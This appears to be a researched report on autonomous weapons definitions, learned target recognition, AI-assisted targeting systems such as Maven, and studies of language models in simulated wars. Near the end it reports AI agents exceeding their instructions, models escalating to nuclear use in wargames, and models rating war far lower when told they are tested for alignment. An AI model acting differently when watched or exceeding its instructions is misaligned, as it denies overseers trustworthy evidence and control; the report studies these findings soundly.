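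This is almost the same line DoD draws between a type of tank and a particular formation of tanks. It presumably keeps most fire-and-forget missiles out of the Geneva category, since crews normally fire them at something they have found. But the two parts of the chair's explanation are hard to reconcile, because one depends on whether people have identified a specific group in a particular attack and the other depends on what the weapon can do. A missile that can either strike a chosen ship or search for any ship of a class is always in the category because of its capability, yet it seems to fall outside when a crew chooses the ship. Under the American definitions, the owner's intention settles the matter. The Geneva group declined to rely on purpose, so it cannot settle the matter that way. The chair asked delegations to read the provisions "together and consistently", which leaves the question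 open.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covered the group's discussions, recorded the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The chair kept the word "lethal" but added a clause to the draft so that a weapon would not be excluded merely because it could also be used without killing anyone. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, did not yet mention loss of life in its main sentence.

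Lundgren and Wood think the adopted wording is far too broad, because many systems that attack only equipment can kill people, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They are right about the breadth, but a test based on the intended target would let any state exempt a weapon by labelling it anti-equipment.

Sari is concerned about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts spoke of components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which suggested that only parts necessary to its operation counted. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have counted. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing and only replaces a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect an object, a separate program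 may classify it, and a launcher somewhere else may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list in advance what belongs to the weapon. A sensor or data-analysis program that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review as part of one, simply because it could supply data for an autonomous attack.

Others worried that the group had conceded too much. In August, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the characterization in the July draft as "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. After the final session, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times). The complaint has some basis in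 the requirement of loss of life, which would exclude an autonomous jammer, for example, but the phrase "operating together" if anything widens the category.

### Seven weapons under five definitions

The definitions are easier to compare using actual weapons. In the simplest case, a crew locates a target and aims a fire-and-forget missile at it. LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, does a more complicated version of the same job when naval personnel assign it a particular ship.

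Brimstone is a British missile used against armoured vehicles. Its radar seeker can search an area and compare the echoes with stored features of such vehicles, so the aircrew does not have to see the target. The Harpy is a small Israeli unmanned aircraft that circles over an area, listens for radar transmissions and dives onto the source. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft. The remaining cases are a landmine and an attack drone that loses the radio link to its operator on the way to a target.

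The answers in the table follow from the wording of each definition and are not official rulings. The column for Taddeo and Blanchard uses the loose, technical reading of "agent". On the strict reading, every answer in that column would be "no".

| Weapon | DoD | ICRC | UK, 2017 | Taddeo and Blanchard | Geneva group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile, target located | Semi-autonomous | No | No | Yes | Probably no |
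| LRASM, sent against a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No | No | Yes | Probably no |
| Brimstone, searching an area for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Yes | No | Yes, but not lethal | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | No | Yes, but not lethal | Yes |
| Landmine | Fits the wording, but the directive excludes mines | Yes | No | Probably no | Unclear |
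| Drone without a link, strikes the target its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No | No | Yes | Probably no |
| Drone without a link, finds a different target | Autonomous | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Several weapons that count as autonomous are old. Phalanx entered service in 1980, according to Sari, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have since adopted it. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. The Harpy dates from the late twentieth century, and landmines are older than both. None of these weapons needs machine learning. LRASM has far more sophisticated software than a landmine, but it is semi-autonomous when a person has picked the ship.

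Definitions of autonomous weapons differ most sharply over landmines. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls the anti-personnel mine an autonomous weapon "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". Lundgren and Wood agree that mines fit the standard view. The American definition seems to cover them too, but the DoD directive excludes mines, which other rules govern. Under the Geneva wording, the answer depends on whether a pressure switch "identifies" and "selects" a victim. One could argue that it does, with a single number as its target profile, the weight that closes the switch, or that the victim does the selecting by stepping there.

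Whether Phalanx counts as lethal depends on how a definition treats purpose. Taddeo and Blanchard would not call it lethal, because its goal is to destroy missiles and aircraft. Under the Geneva text it is lethal, since it can fire on an aircraft with a pilot inside. DoD does not need to settle the question, because it defines autonomy without reference to lethality. It also does not require the senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack.

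Brimstone can change category from one flight to the next. If the crew sends it to search an area for any armoured vehicle, it is autonomous under the American, Red Cross and Geneva definitions. If the crew has found a particular column of tanks and sets the search area around it, the missile is semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because the column is a specific target group. Later versions can also follow a laser spot, so somebody can point out one vehicle among several. If the operator guides the missile by laser all the way, Directive 3000.09 does not apply, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

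A drone that loses its communications link and carries on to the vehicle its operator had marked is in much the same position as a fire-and-forget missile. If the vehicle has gone and the drone turns to another that looks similar, the drone has picked the target. The 2012 version of the American directive required uncrewed platforms with semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. DoD left that rule out of the 2023 version but kept a more general one, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions must end it or obtain further input. A drone that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so if the intended vehicle has gone, it should break off.

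Even when the link is not an issue, people can disagree about what the target was. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Outlook India, operators directed the drone toward the station, and its software then picked a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. If the target was the station, the operators chose it and the software only chose where to hit it, much as a missile might aim for the middle of a ship. If the target was the tanks, the software chose them, and the attack was autonomous. None of the definitions specifies how large or small a target is, so the same strike can be classed as autonomous or not.

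## Learned target recognition: when training replaces written rules

The Harpy attacks radars, which are fairly easy to describe to a machine. A radar transmits at certain frequencies, in pulses of a certain length and spacing, so engineers can write the target profile as a short list of numbers. A tank in ordinary video is much harder to describe. It looks different from the front and from above, in snow and in mud, and crews now cover their tanks with nets and welded cages. A hand-written rule for recognising one would need a great many exceptions.

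Developers of newer weapons train a program to recognise targets instead of writing a rule. They collect thousands of pictures, label the ones that contain a tank, and run a program that adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find something to attack. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), the Harpy was the main one in service until about 2015. Since then at least 24 models have appeared in 16 countries, and their possible targets have widened to include armoured vehicles and individual people. Much of this rests on published specifications, and governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the software can do and whether anyone has used it without supervision.

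### How a recogniser learns

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million of them, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. Most modern image recognisers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The network multiplies the picture's numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces a total, z, for each category of object. A standard formula converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

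score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −1 gives 0.27.

Suppose a training picture shows a tank and the network scores it at 0.27. The training software calculates a penalty, −ln(score), which is 1.31 here and would be only 0.13 at a score of 0.88. For a picture without a tank the penalty is −ln(1 − score), so high scores cost more. The software then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a weight in the last layer the step is:

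change in weight = step size × (label − score) × the number the weight multiplies

The label is 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else. With a step size of 0.1 and an input of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.04. The next time the network processes this picture, the score will be slightly higher. The software goes through the whole collection in this way, usually many times. (Large language models learn by the same kind of adjustment, mostly from text.)

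People have to label the training data. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, describes how a Ukrainian team called Avengers organised this work. The team began as volunteers and later joined the defence ministry. It wrote formal labelling rules, on matters such as image resolution and season, so that the volunteers and companies helping it would label consistently.

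The team also set aside images for testing its models. A network can do well on its training images by picking up their quirks, so developers need to test it on images it has never processed. For a particular Russian tank, the test images include examples in other colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net.

Avengers found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. Small models also suit the cheap computers on drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, notes that developers can put learned software on drones more easily when they train it for a specific, predictable task that needs little processing power or memory.

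### From a score to an attack

Developers or users choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and the software treats anything that scores at or above it as a target. What happens next depends on the rest of the system. On an analyst's screen, the software may draw a box around the vehicle. On a piloted drone, it may offer a lock that the pilot can accept. In an autonomous weapon, reaching the threshold can start the attack, perhaps after further checks, such as whether the software detects the target in several consecutive video frames and whether the object is inside the permitted area.

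Training pushes scores up for tanks and down for everything else in the pictures the developers collected. The mixture of objects on a battlefield may be quite different, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the object is a tank.

With a lower threshold, the weapon detects more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. Unless every tank scores higher than every other object, no setting eliminates both errors. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides before launch how many real targets the weapon may miss in order to hit fewer wrong ones. This is a human decision about the use of force, but an engineer may make it months earlier, and the officer who launches the weapon may not know what threshold was chosen.

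### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A weapon that uses a learned system usually does not have to keep learning during its mission. Developers can freeze the model, which means fixing its weights before anyone uses it. A frozen model gives the same picture the same score on the first day and on the hundredth.

In that narrow sense it is as predictable as a homing missile's steering rule. But engineers can work out on paper where the steering rule will fail, and they can't do that for a network with millions of weights. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call such systems opaque because even their developers cannot reliably trace how an input leads to an output. People disagree about whether opacity should rule out some uses, but it forces developers to look for failures by testing.

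Developers can also replace one frozen model with another. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones and a trained model to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings and then updates all the stations remotely. Wood and Rebera point out that when developers retrain a model every few weeks or months, the next version may arrive before anyone has finished examining the last.

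A model that keeps learning in the field changes its own weights, so two identical drones could leave the factory together and respond differently to the same truck a month later. An enemy could also try to influence the learning, for example by showing the drones many decoys. Wood and Rebera add that if a system can rewrite its own program, nobody can be certain after a mission what code was running. Lundgren and Wood argued that no state could carry out the required legal review of new weapons that work this way.

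### Unfamiliar and deceptive pictures

Training finds whatever pattern separates the labelled pictures, which may not be the one people had in mind. If nearly all the tank pictures were taken in summer, green fields may raise the network's score for "tank". The network then does well on pictures that resemble the training collection but can fail badly on others. Engineers call this difference between the training pictures and later ones distribution shift.

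In 2022 Russian columns were driving along Ukrainian highways, so the Avengers team trained its first models on labelled footage from fixed roadside cameras. Then Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, and in most areas their vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. The new footage came from drones, with different angles and resolutions and vehicles of widely varying apparent size. The roadside models lost much of their value, even though neither their weights nor the tanks had changed.

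An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery pieces. CSIS lists such decoys among the things that confuse recognition software, but elsewhere credits the software with spotting decoys that fool the human eye. Both may be true at different times, because a network trained on pictures of one decoy can learn to tell it from the real vehicle but may be fooled when the enemy builds a different one. Missile designers had the same trouble with flares. Retraining can be faster than inventing a new rule, but somebody first has to notice the new decoy and collect pictures of it.

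Laboratory researchers have known of a subtler method since about 2013. Changes to an image that are too faint for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. In a later experiment, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. The attacker uses a calculation similar to training, but leaves the weights alone and finds which changes to the pixels would move the score in the desired direction.

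A pattern that fools the network is easiest to design with a copy of that network, which an enemy can recover from a drone that crashes behind its lines. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software, mainly to stop Russia from copying it, and this should also make such patterns harder to design. Getting a pattern to work on a muddy vehicle, from every angle and distance, is harder than getting it to work on a clean sign.

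### How an accurate recogniser can be mostly wrong

Even under familiar conditions, an accurate recogniser can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a drone searches an area where one object in every 1,000 is a target, and its recogniser detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. Among 100,000 objects, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and 999 of the 99,900 other objects. So 999 of the 1,094 flagged objects, about 91%, are not targets.

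In general, if b is the proportion of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the rate of wrong flags, then:

share of flagged objects that are not targets = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + d × b]

The result depends heavily on b, the base rate. If one object in ten is a target, as might happen over an armoured column, the same recogniser is wrong about only 9% of the objects it flags. Where a drone is sent can therefore matter more than a lot of engineering. The threshold also matters, as these invented settings for a single recogniser show.

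| Threshold | Targets detected | Other objects wrongly flagged | Flags that are wrong, 1 target in 1,000 objects | Flags that are wrong, 1 target in 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 98% | 31% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 11% | 0.1% |

The high setting misses one real target in five, so an army short of drones might reject it. But missing a tank is a mistake the army may be able to correct later, unlike attacking an ambulance.

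Published error rates are hard to interpret without this arithmetic. CSIS gives Zvook's rate of false positives as 1.6%. If that means 1.6% of its alerts are false, the result is excellent. If it means 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alert, the stations must mistake a fair number of lorries for threats. Either rate is tolerable for Zvook because Ukrainian crews respond to an alert by switching on a radar to check, but a weapon that attacked on the alert would have no such check.

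A drone's camera takes many frames of each object, and software can require the same classification in several of them. This helps with random errors, such as those caused by momentary glare. It helps much less when a tractor resembles the tanks in the training data, because the tractor will resemble them in the next frame too.

### What 300 successful trials establish

If a recogniser completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no more than about 1%. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failure-free trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials, so 3,000 such trials bound the rate at about 0.1%.

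A bound of 1% may not be good enough. A recogniser that makes no errors on 300 objects that are not targets could still wrongly flag 1% of such objects. At that rate, 91% of the flagged objects in the example above were not targets. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to support the 0.01% rate in the table's bottom row.

Testers cannot fire 30,000 missiles, but a computer can quickly score 30,000 recorded pictures. But the calculation assumes independent trials, drawn from the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Thousands of frames of the same ten tractors are closer to ten trials than to thousands, and 300 successes over dry summer fields are little evidence of how the system will perform over snow. Retraining also produces a different model, to which the old results do not automatically apply.

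### Cheongeom's 800,000 frames

The South Korean missile Cheongeom shows how little readers can learn from a published training figure. Helicopters fire it at armoured vehicles up to 8 kilometres away. Udoshi's *South Korea completes development of Cheongeom ATGM*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, quotes a December 2022 announcement by DAPA, South Korea's arms procurement agency. According to DAPA, the missile's software has undergone "deep learning of over 800,000 frames of target images", which lets it "automatically capture fixed targets without the operator's intervention in case of an emergency".

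Normally the crew picks the target before launch, and an operator can redirect the missile in flight. DAPA's phrase doesn't specify what counts as an emergency, though a broken link to the operator is an obvious candidate. As with a drone that loses its link, the missile's category would depend on whether the software finds the crew's chosen tank again or selects another vehicle.

Wood and colleagues calculate that the 800,000 frames would last about nine and a quarter hours at cinema's 24 frames per second, and only 3.7 hours at 60. They doubt that less than ten hours of footage is enough for a weapon that destroys vehicles and probably kills the people inside.

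The doubt is fair, but running time is a poor measure of training data. Wood and colleagues themselves think the developers probably chose still frames with care, and 800,000 varied stills would be a large collection. A standard academic collection from the 2010s, which researchers used to train recognisers for 1,000 kinds of object, has about 1.3 million. But 800,000 consecutive frames of a few parked tanks would in effect be a very small collection. The value of the frames depends on how many vehicles, backgrounds, seasons and angles they cover, and how many show things that merely look like tanks.

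Test results would be more informative than either number. Kadidal (2026), in *South Korea completes Cheongeom missile final certification*, reports that a helicopter fired the missile on 10 March 2026 and that DAPA described it as "accurately hitting the target". By the reasoning above, one success in one trial excludes, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. But according to FlightGlobal's *South Korean anti-tank missile clears key hurdle before deployment*, the firing was meant to confirm that the mass-produced missile performs like the one from the development programme. If the crew picked the target, the hit is no evidence about the automatic capture.

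South Korea went ahead on this basis. The Asia Business Daily's *Cheonggeom Air-to-Ground Missile to Enter Mass Production in Q2* reported that deployment was planned for the second quarter of 2026 and listed more advanced AI among the possible upgrades.

### Ukraine's last-mile drones

Ukraine has used this sort of software far more than South Korea. Its pilots steer small explosive drones through a video link, which often fails as the drone nears its target. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, and hills can block the signal as the drone descends. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 to 42 metres.

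"Last-mile" guidance steers a drone on its final approach. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which CSIS saw demonstrated, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch to lock on. A red square appears around the truck, one algorithm tracks it, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the outline. The module costs about $50 to $100. Because the lock happens before the drone comes within the jammer's range, losing the link after that matters little.

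People in Ukraine commonly call all of this software AI, but only some of it is learned. According to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), basic systems need no training because they follow a patch of the image that contrasts with its surroundings. More advanced ones use a trained model to tell types of object apart, so they stay locked on a target in a cluttered scene. Figures for "AI-guided" drones include both kinds.

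The best-known figures come from interviews CSIS published in March 2025. Autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The interviewees were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom had a product to sell. A hit meant landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone might strike a tank without disabling it. The 10–20% baseline is for ordinary pilots, and highly skilled ones already hit 30–50% of the time, so their gain would be closer to a doubling. United24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim that AI makes inexperienced operators up to four times as effective, which fits the CSIS range and may not be independent of it.

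The highest figure from 2026 comes from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. It puts the success rate of one model, the Hornet, "above 80%", according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The channel has no motive to flatter Ukraine, but it might exaggerate the danger to get better defences. Observers under attack also notice explosions more readily than drones that crash out of sight, which could inflate the figure.

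Use has grown quickly. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that large-scale AI guidance began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on the longer-range drones that attack supply convoys. Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency Brave1 reported a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry and Brave1 have also run large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it.

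A trial like this is much better evidence than an interview because every drone faces the same task and testers count the misses. It measures whether the drone can find and hit the right vehicle. To learn how often it would attack the wrong one, testers would also have to add vans, tractors and burnt-out wrecks to the range.

Hit rates have the same limitation, because they measure whether the drone reached the object it had locked on to, whatever that object was. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports a pilot's account of striking "what appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, a hit he thought impossible without AI. The hit was due to the software, but the pilot identified the target, and the hit rate would be the same if he had been wrong.

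The base-rate problem hardly arises when a pilot chooses the target, because the software only has to track that one vehicle. The problem returns when the software searches for targets itself. The Ukrainian firm ZIR sells a module whose trained model recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. According to CSIS, ZIR is working toward drones that find and attack targets in a set zone without a communications link. The module classifies by appearance, which doesn't reveal whether a minivan at the front is carrying soldiers or a family.

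Long-range drones are moving the same way. In early 2025, operators still flew the final approach mainly by hand on the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment in live video.

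CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) concludes that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, then find, identify and strike a target entirely by itself. Russia's V2U comes closest. The recogniser on a fully autonomous drone would have to classify every object along the way, most of which would not be targets.

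## General-purpose AI in targeting

A network trained to recognise tanks can only score how likely a picture is to show a tank. It cannot suggest which target to attack, pick a bomb or draft the order. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can attempt all of these tasks because its developers trained it on an enormous range of text instead of one set of labelled pictures. Since late 2024 the US armed forces have connected such models to the software they use to plan strikes.

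### What makes a model general

A narrow recogniser takes an image of a set size and returns a score for each category on its list. A language model accepts almost any text, and many now accept images too. The model builds its answer in pieces, each roughly a word or part of one, and calculates the probability of every possible next piece from everything that came before. The answer can therefore be a summary, a ranking, a computer program or a plan.

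Developers set a recogniser's goal through the labels on its training pictures, so to make it look for radar vans instead of tanks, they have to collect new pictures and retrain it. Staff can give a language model a new goal by typing it, but ordinary language is vague. If an officer asks for "the most important air-defence sites near the coast", the answer depends on how the model interprets "important" and "near", and the officer may not notice that interpretation.

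Developers can also connect a language model to other programs so that it can carry out a plan with many steps. For example, a controlling program sends the model's output to a database, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. A model used this way is called an "agent". The person who set the goal does not have to see the intermediate steps. In several tests in 2026, AI agents took actions that went beyond their instructions.

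For the use of force, the most important difference between a recogniser and a general-purpose model is how engineers can test them. They can run a recogniser on labelled pictures and count its errors, but a plan written by a general-purpose model has no correct label to check it against. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, observes that decisions in a conflict rarely have a single right answer. Statistical limits on the failure rate are also harder to establish for a general-purpose model, because they assume trials drawn from the conditions of use, and nobody can list those conditions for a model that accepts any request.

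Decision-support systems, which advise people but do not release weapons, can be narrow or general. Wood and colleagues describe a narrow system from Clearview AI, a company that has offered its service to Ukraine. It matches faces against what the company says are 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media. They also describe a general system, MetaConstellation, from the data-analysis company Palantir. It combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and lets users ask questions about it in plain English.

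### What Maven does

The best-documented American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. It began in 2017 as a narrow project. The Pentagon wanted software that would sort through drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Google withdrew in 2018 because its employees were uneasy about helping the Pentagon, and Palantir took over, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

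Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. Defense One lists its three main functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. Some of its parts are narrow models that detect objects in images. Maven checks these detections against military databases and other sources, works out which friendly unit is best placed to attack, and proposes a route and a munition. A commander can then choose a strike package by clicking on a screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

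Traditionally, intelligence staff compile thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist then matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Maven speeds up parts of this process, although Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials credit Maven with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Palantir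 sells the system, and Sankar's comparison covers speed but not accuracy.

Maven has also spread beyond targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses.

### Claude's part in Maven

Klare writes that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was added to Maven in late 2024, and that commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, saying that it helps coordinate Maven's other modules and simplifies the operator's work but does not itself recommend targets. It argues that Maven does not need Claude, because the software that fuses data and assesses damage is older than any language model.

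The BBC's sources in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, published by MyJoyOnline, give an account closer to Klare's. They say analysts organised satellite and drone imagery in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Several of these sources are anonymous, but they include former defence officials and contractors who worked closely with the Pentagon on AI.

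The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "recommend" can mean several things. Suppose a recogniser finds 40 missile batteries and a language model ranks them. The language model found none of the targets, but its ranking influences which ones a busy commander looks at first. A one-page brief has a similar influence, because whatever writes it leaves out most of the evidence.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the under secretary Emil Michael as saying in September that Maven had switched "months ago". But the BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it, including in operations against Iran, as late as the week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped.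 Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

General-purpose models are interchangeable to some extent, because a new model can work from the same plain-language instructions without new labelled pictures. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, took the slow removal of Claude as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play". Two models can also respond differently to the same instructions, so test results for one are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

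### The Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a set of AI agents to work alongside such systems. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and three regional commands are taking part. According to MeriTalk, officials said the agents would also recommend courses of action and speed up work that staff now coordinate by hand.

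The release states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Much depends on the meaning of "select", as it does in definitions of autonomous weapons. An officer using a chatbot decides what to ask, whereas agents that scan continuously determine which events a commander hears about and which options come with them. The commander still decides whether to attack, but has less say in what to consider.

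### Language models in simulated crises

Outsiders cannot test Maven, so researchers have put publicly available language models through simulated crises. In most of these studies the model plays the leader of a country, a far larger role than the Pentagon says it gives any model. The results are therefore poor predictions of what Maven would recommend, though they are better evidence of how steady the models are when circumstances change.

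Rivera and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf models in a wargame, in an early study of this kind that Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI summarised in a policy brief (Stanford HAI, 2024). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

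Drinkall adapted their code to examine which targets models attack. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a railway station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

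| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

A simulation allows up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), and even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target only about once in 70 actions. Over that many actions, this rate was enough to produce at least one such strike in two out of three simulations. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks, and the mean for the targets chosen rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He uses these figures to compare models, not to predict real harm.

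All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and only the difference in civilian strikes between Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 was statistically clear. The list also labelled the hospital as a hospital, so any model that struck it did so despite the label. In real targeting, the harder problem is often identifying which buildings are hospitals.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how far newer models would escalate. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously on each turn. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only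 verbal descriptions of them, with no numbers to show which were more extreme.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, so every model took 14 sides. Converted from Payne's percentages into counts, the results were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
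| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Two of the three all-out wars were partly accidental, because Payne's software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focuses on this feature. The criticism is fair about the wars themselves, but GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

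GPT-5.2 played six sides in open-ended games and used tactical nuclear weapons as one of them. In games with a deadline, it used them as all eight of the sides it played. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. He also gave the models roles, including a leader he described as unpredictable, which may account for some of the aggression. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, criticises commentators who took the study as proof that AI will inevitably create new routes to escalation. Twenty-one games cannot prove that, but they show that a model restrained in one setting can be extreme in another.

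Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war. Each scenario described five factors as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 ratings.

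The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29. Ratings fell for all 20 models, by between about 5 and 27 points. The reasons behind the ratings also seem to have changed. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. That happened mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight on civilian victims.

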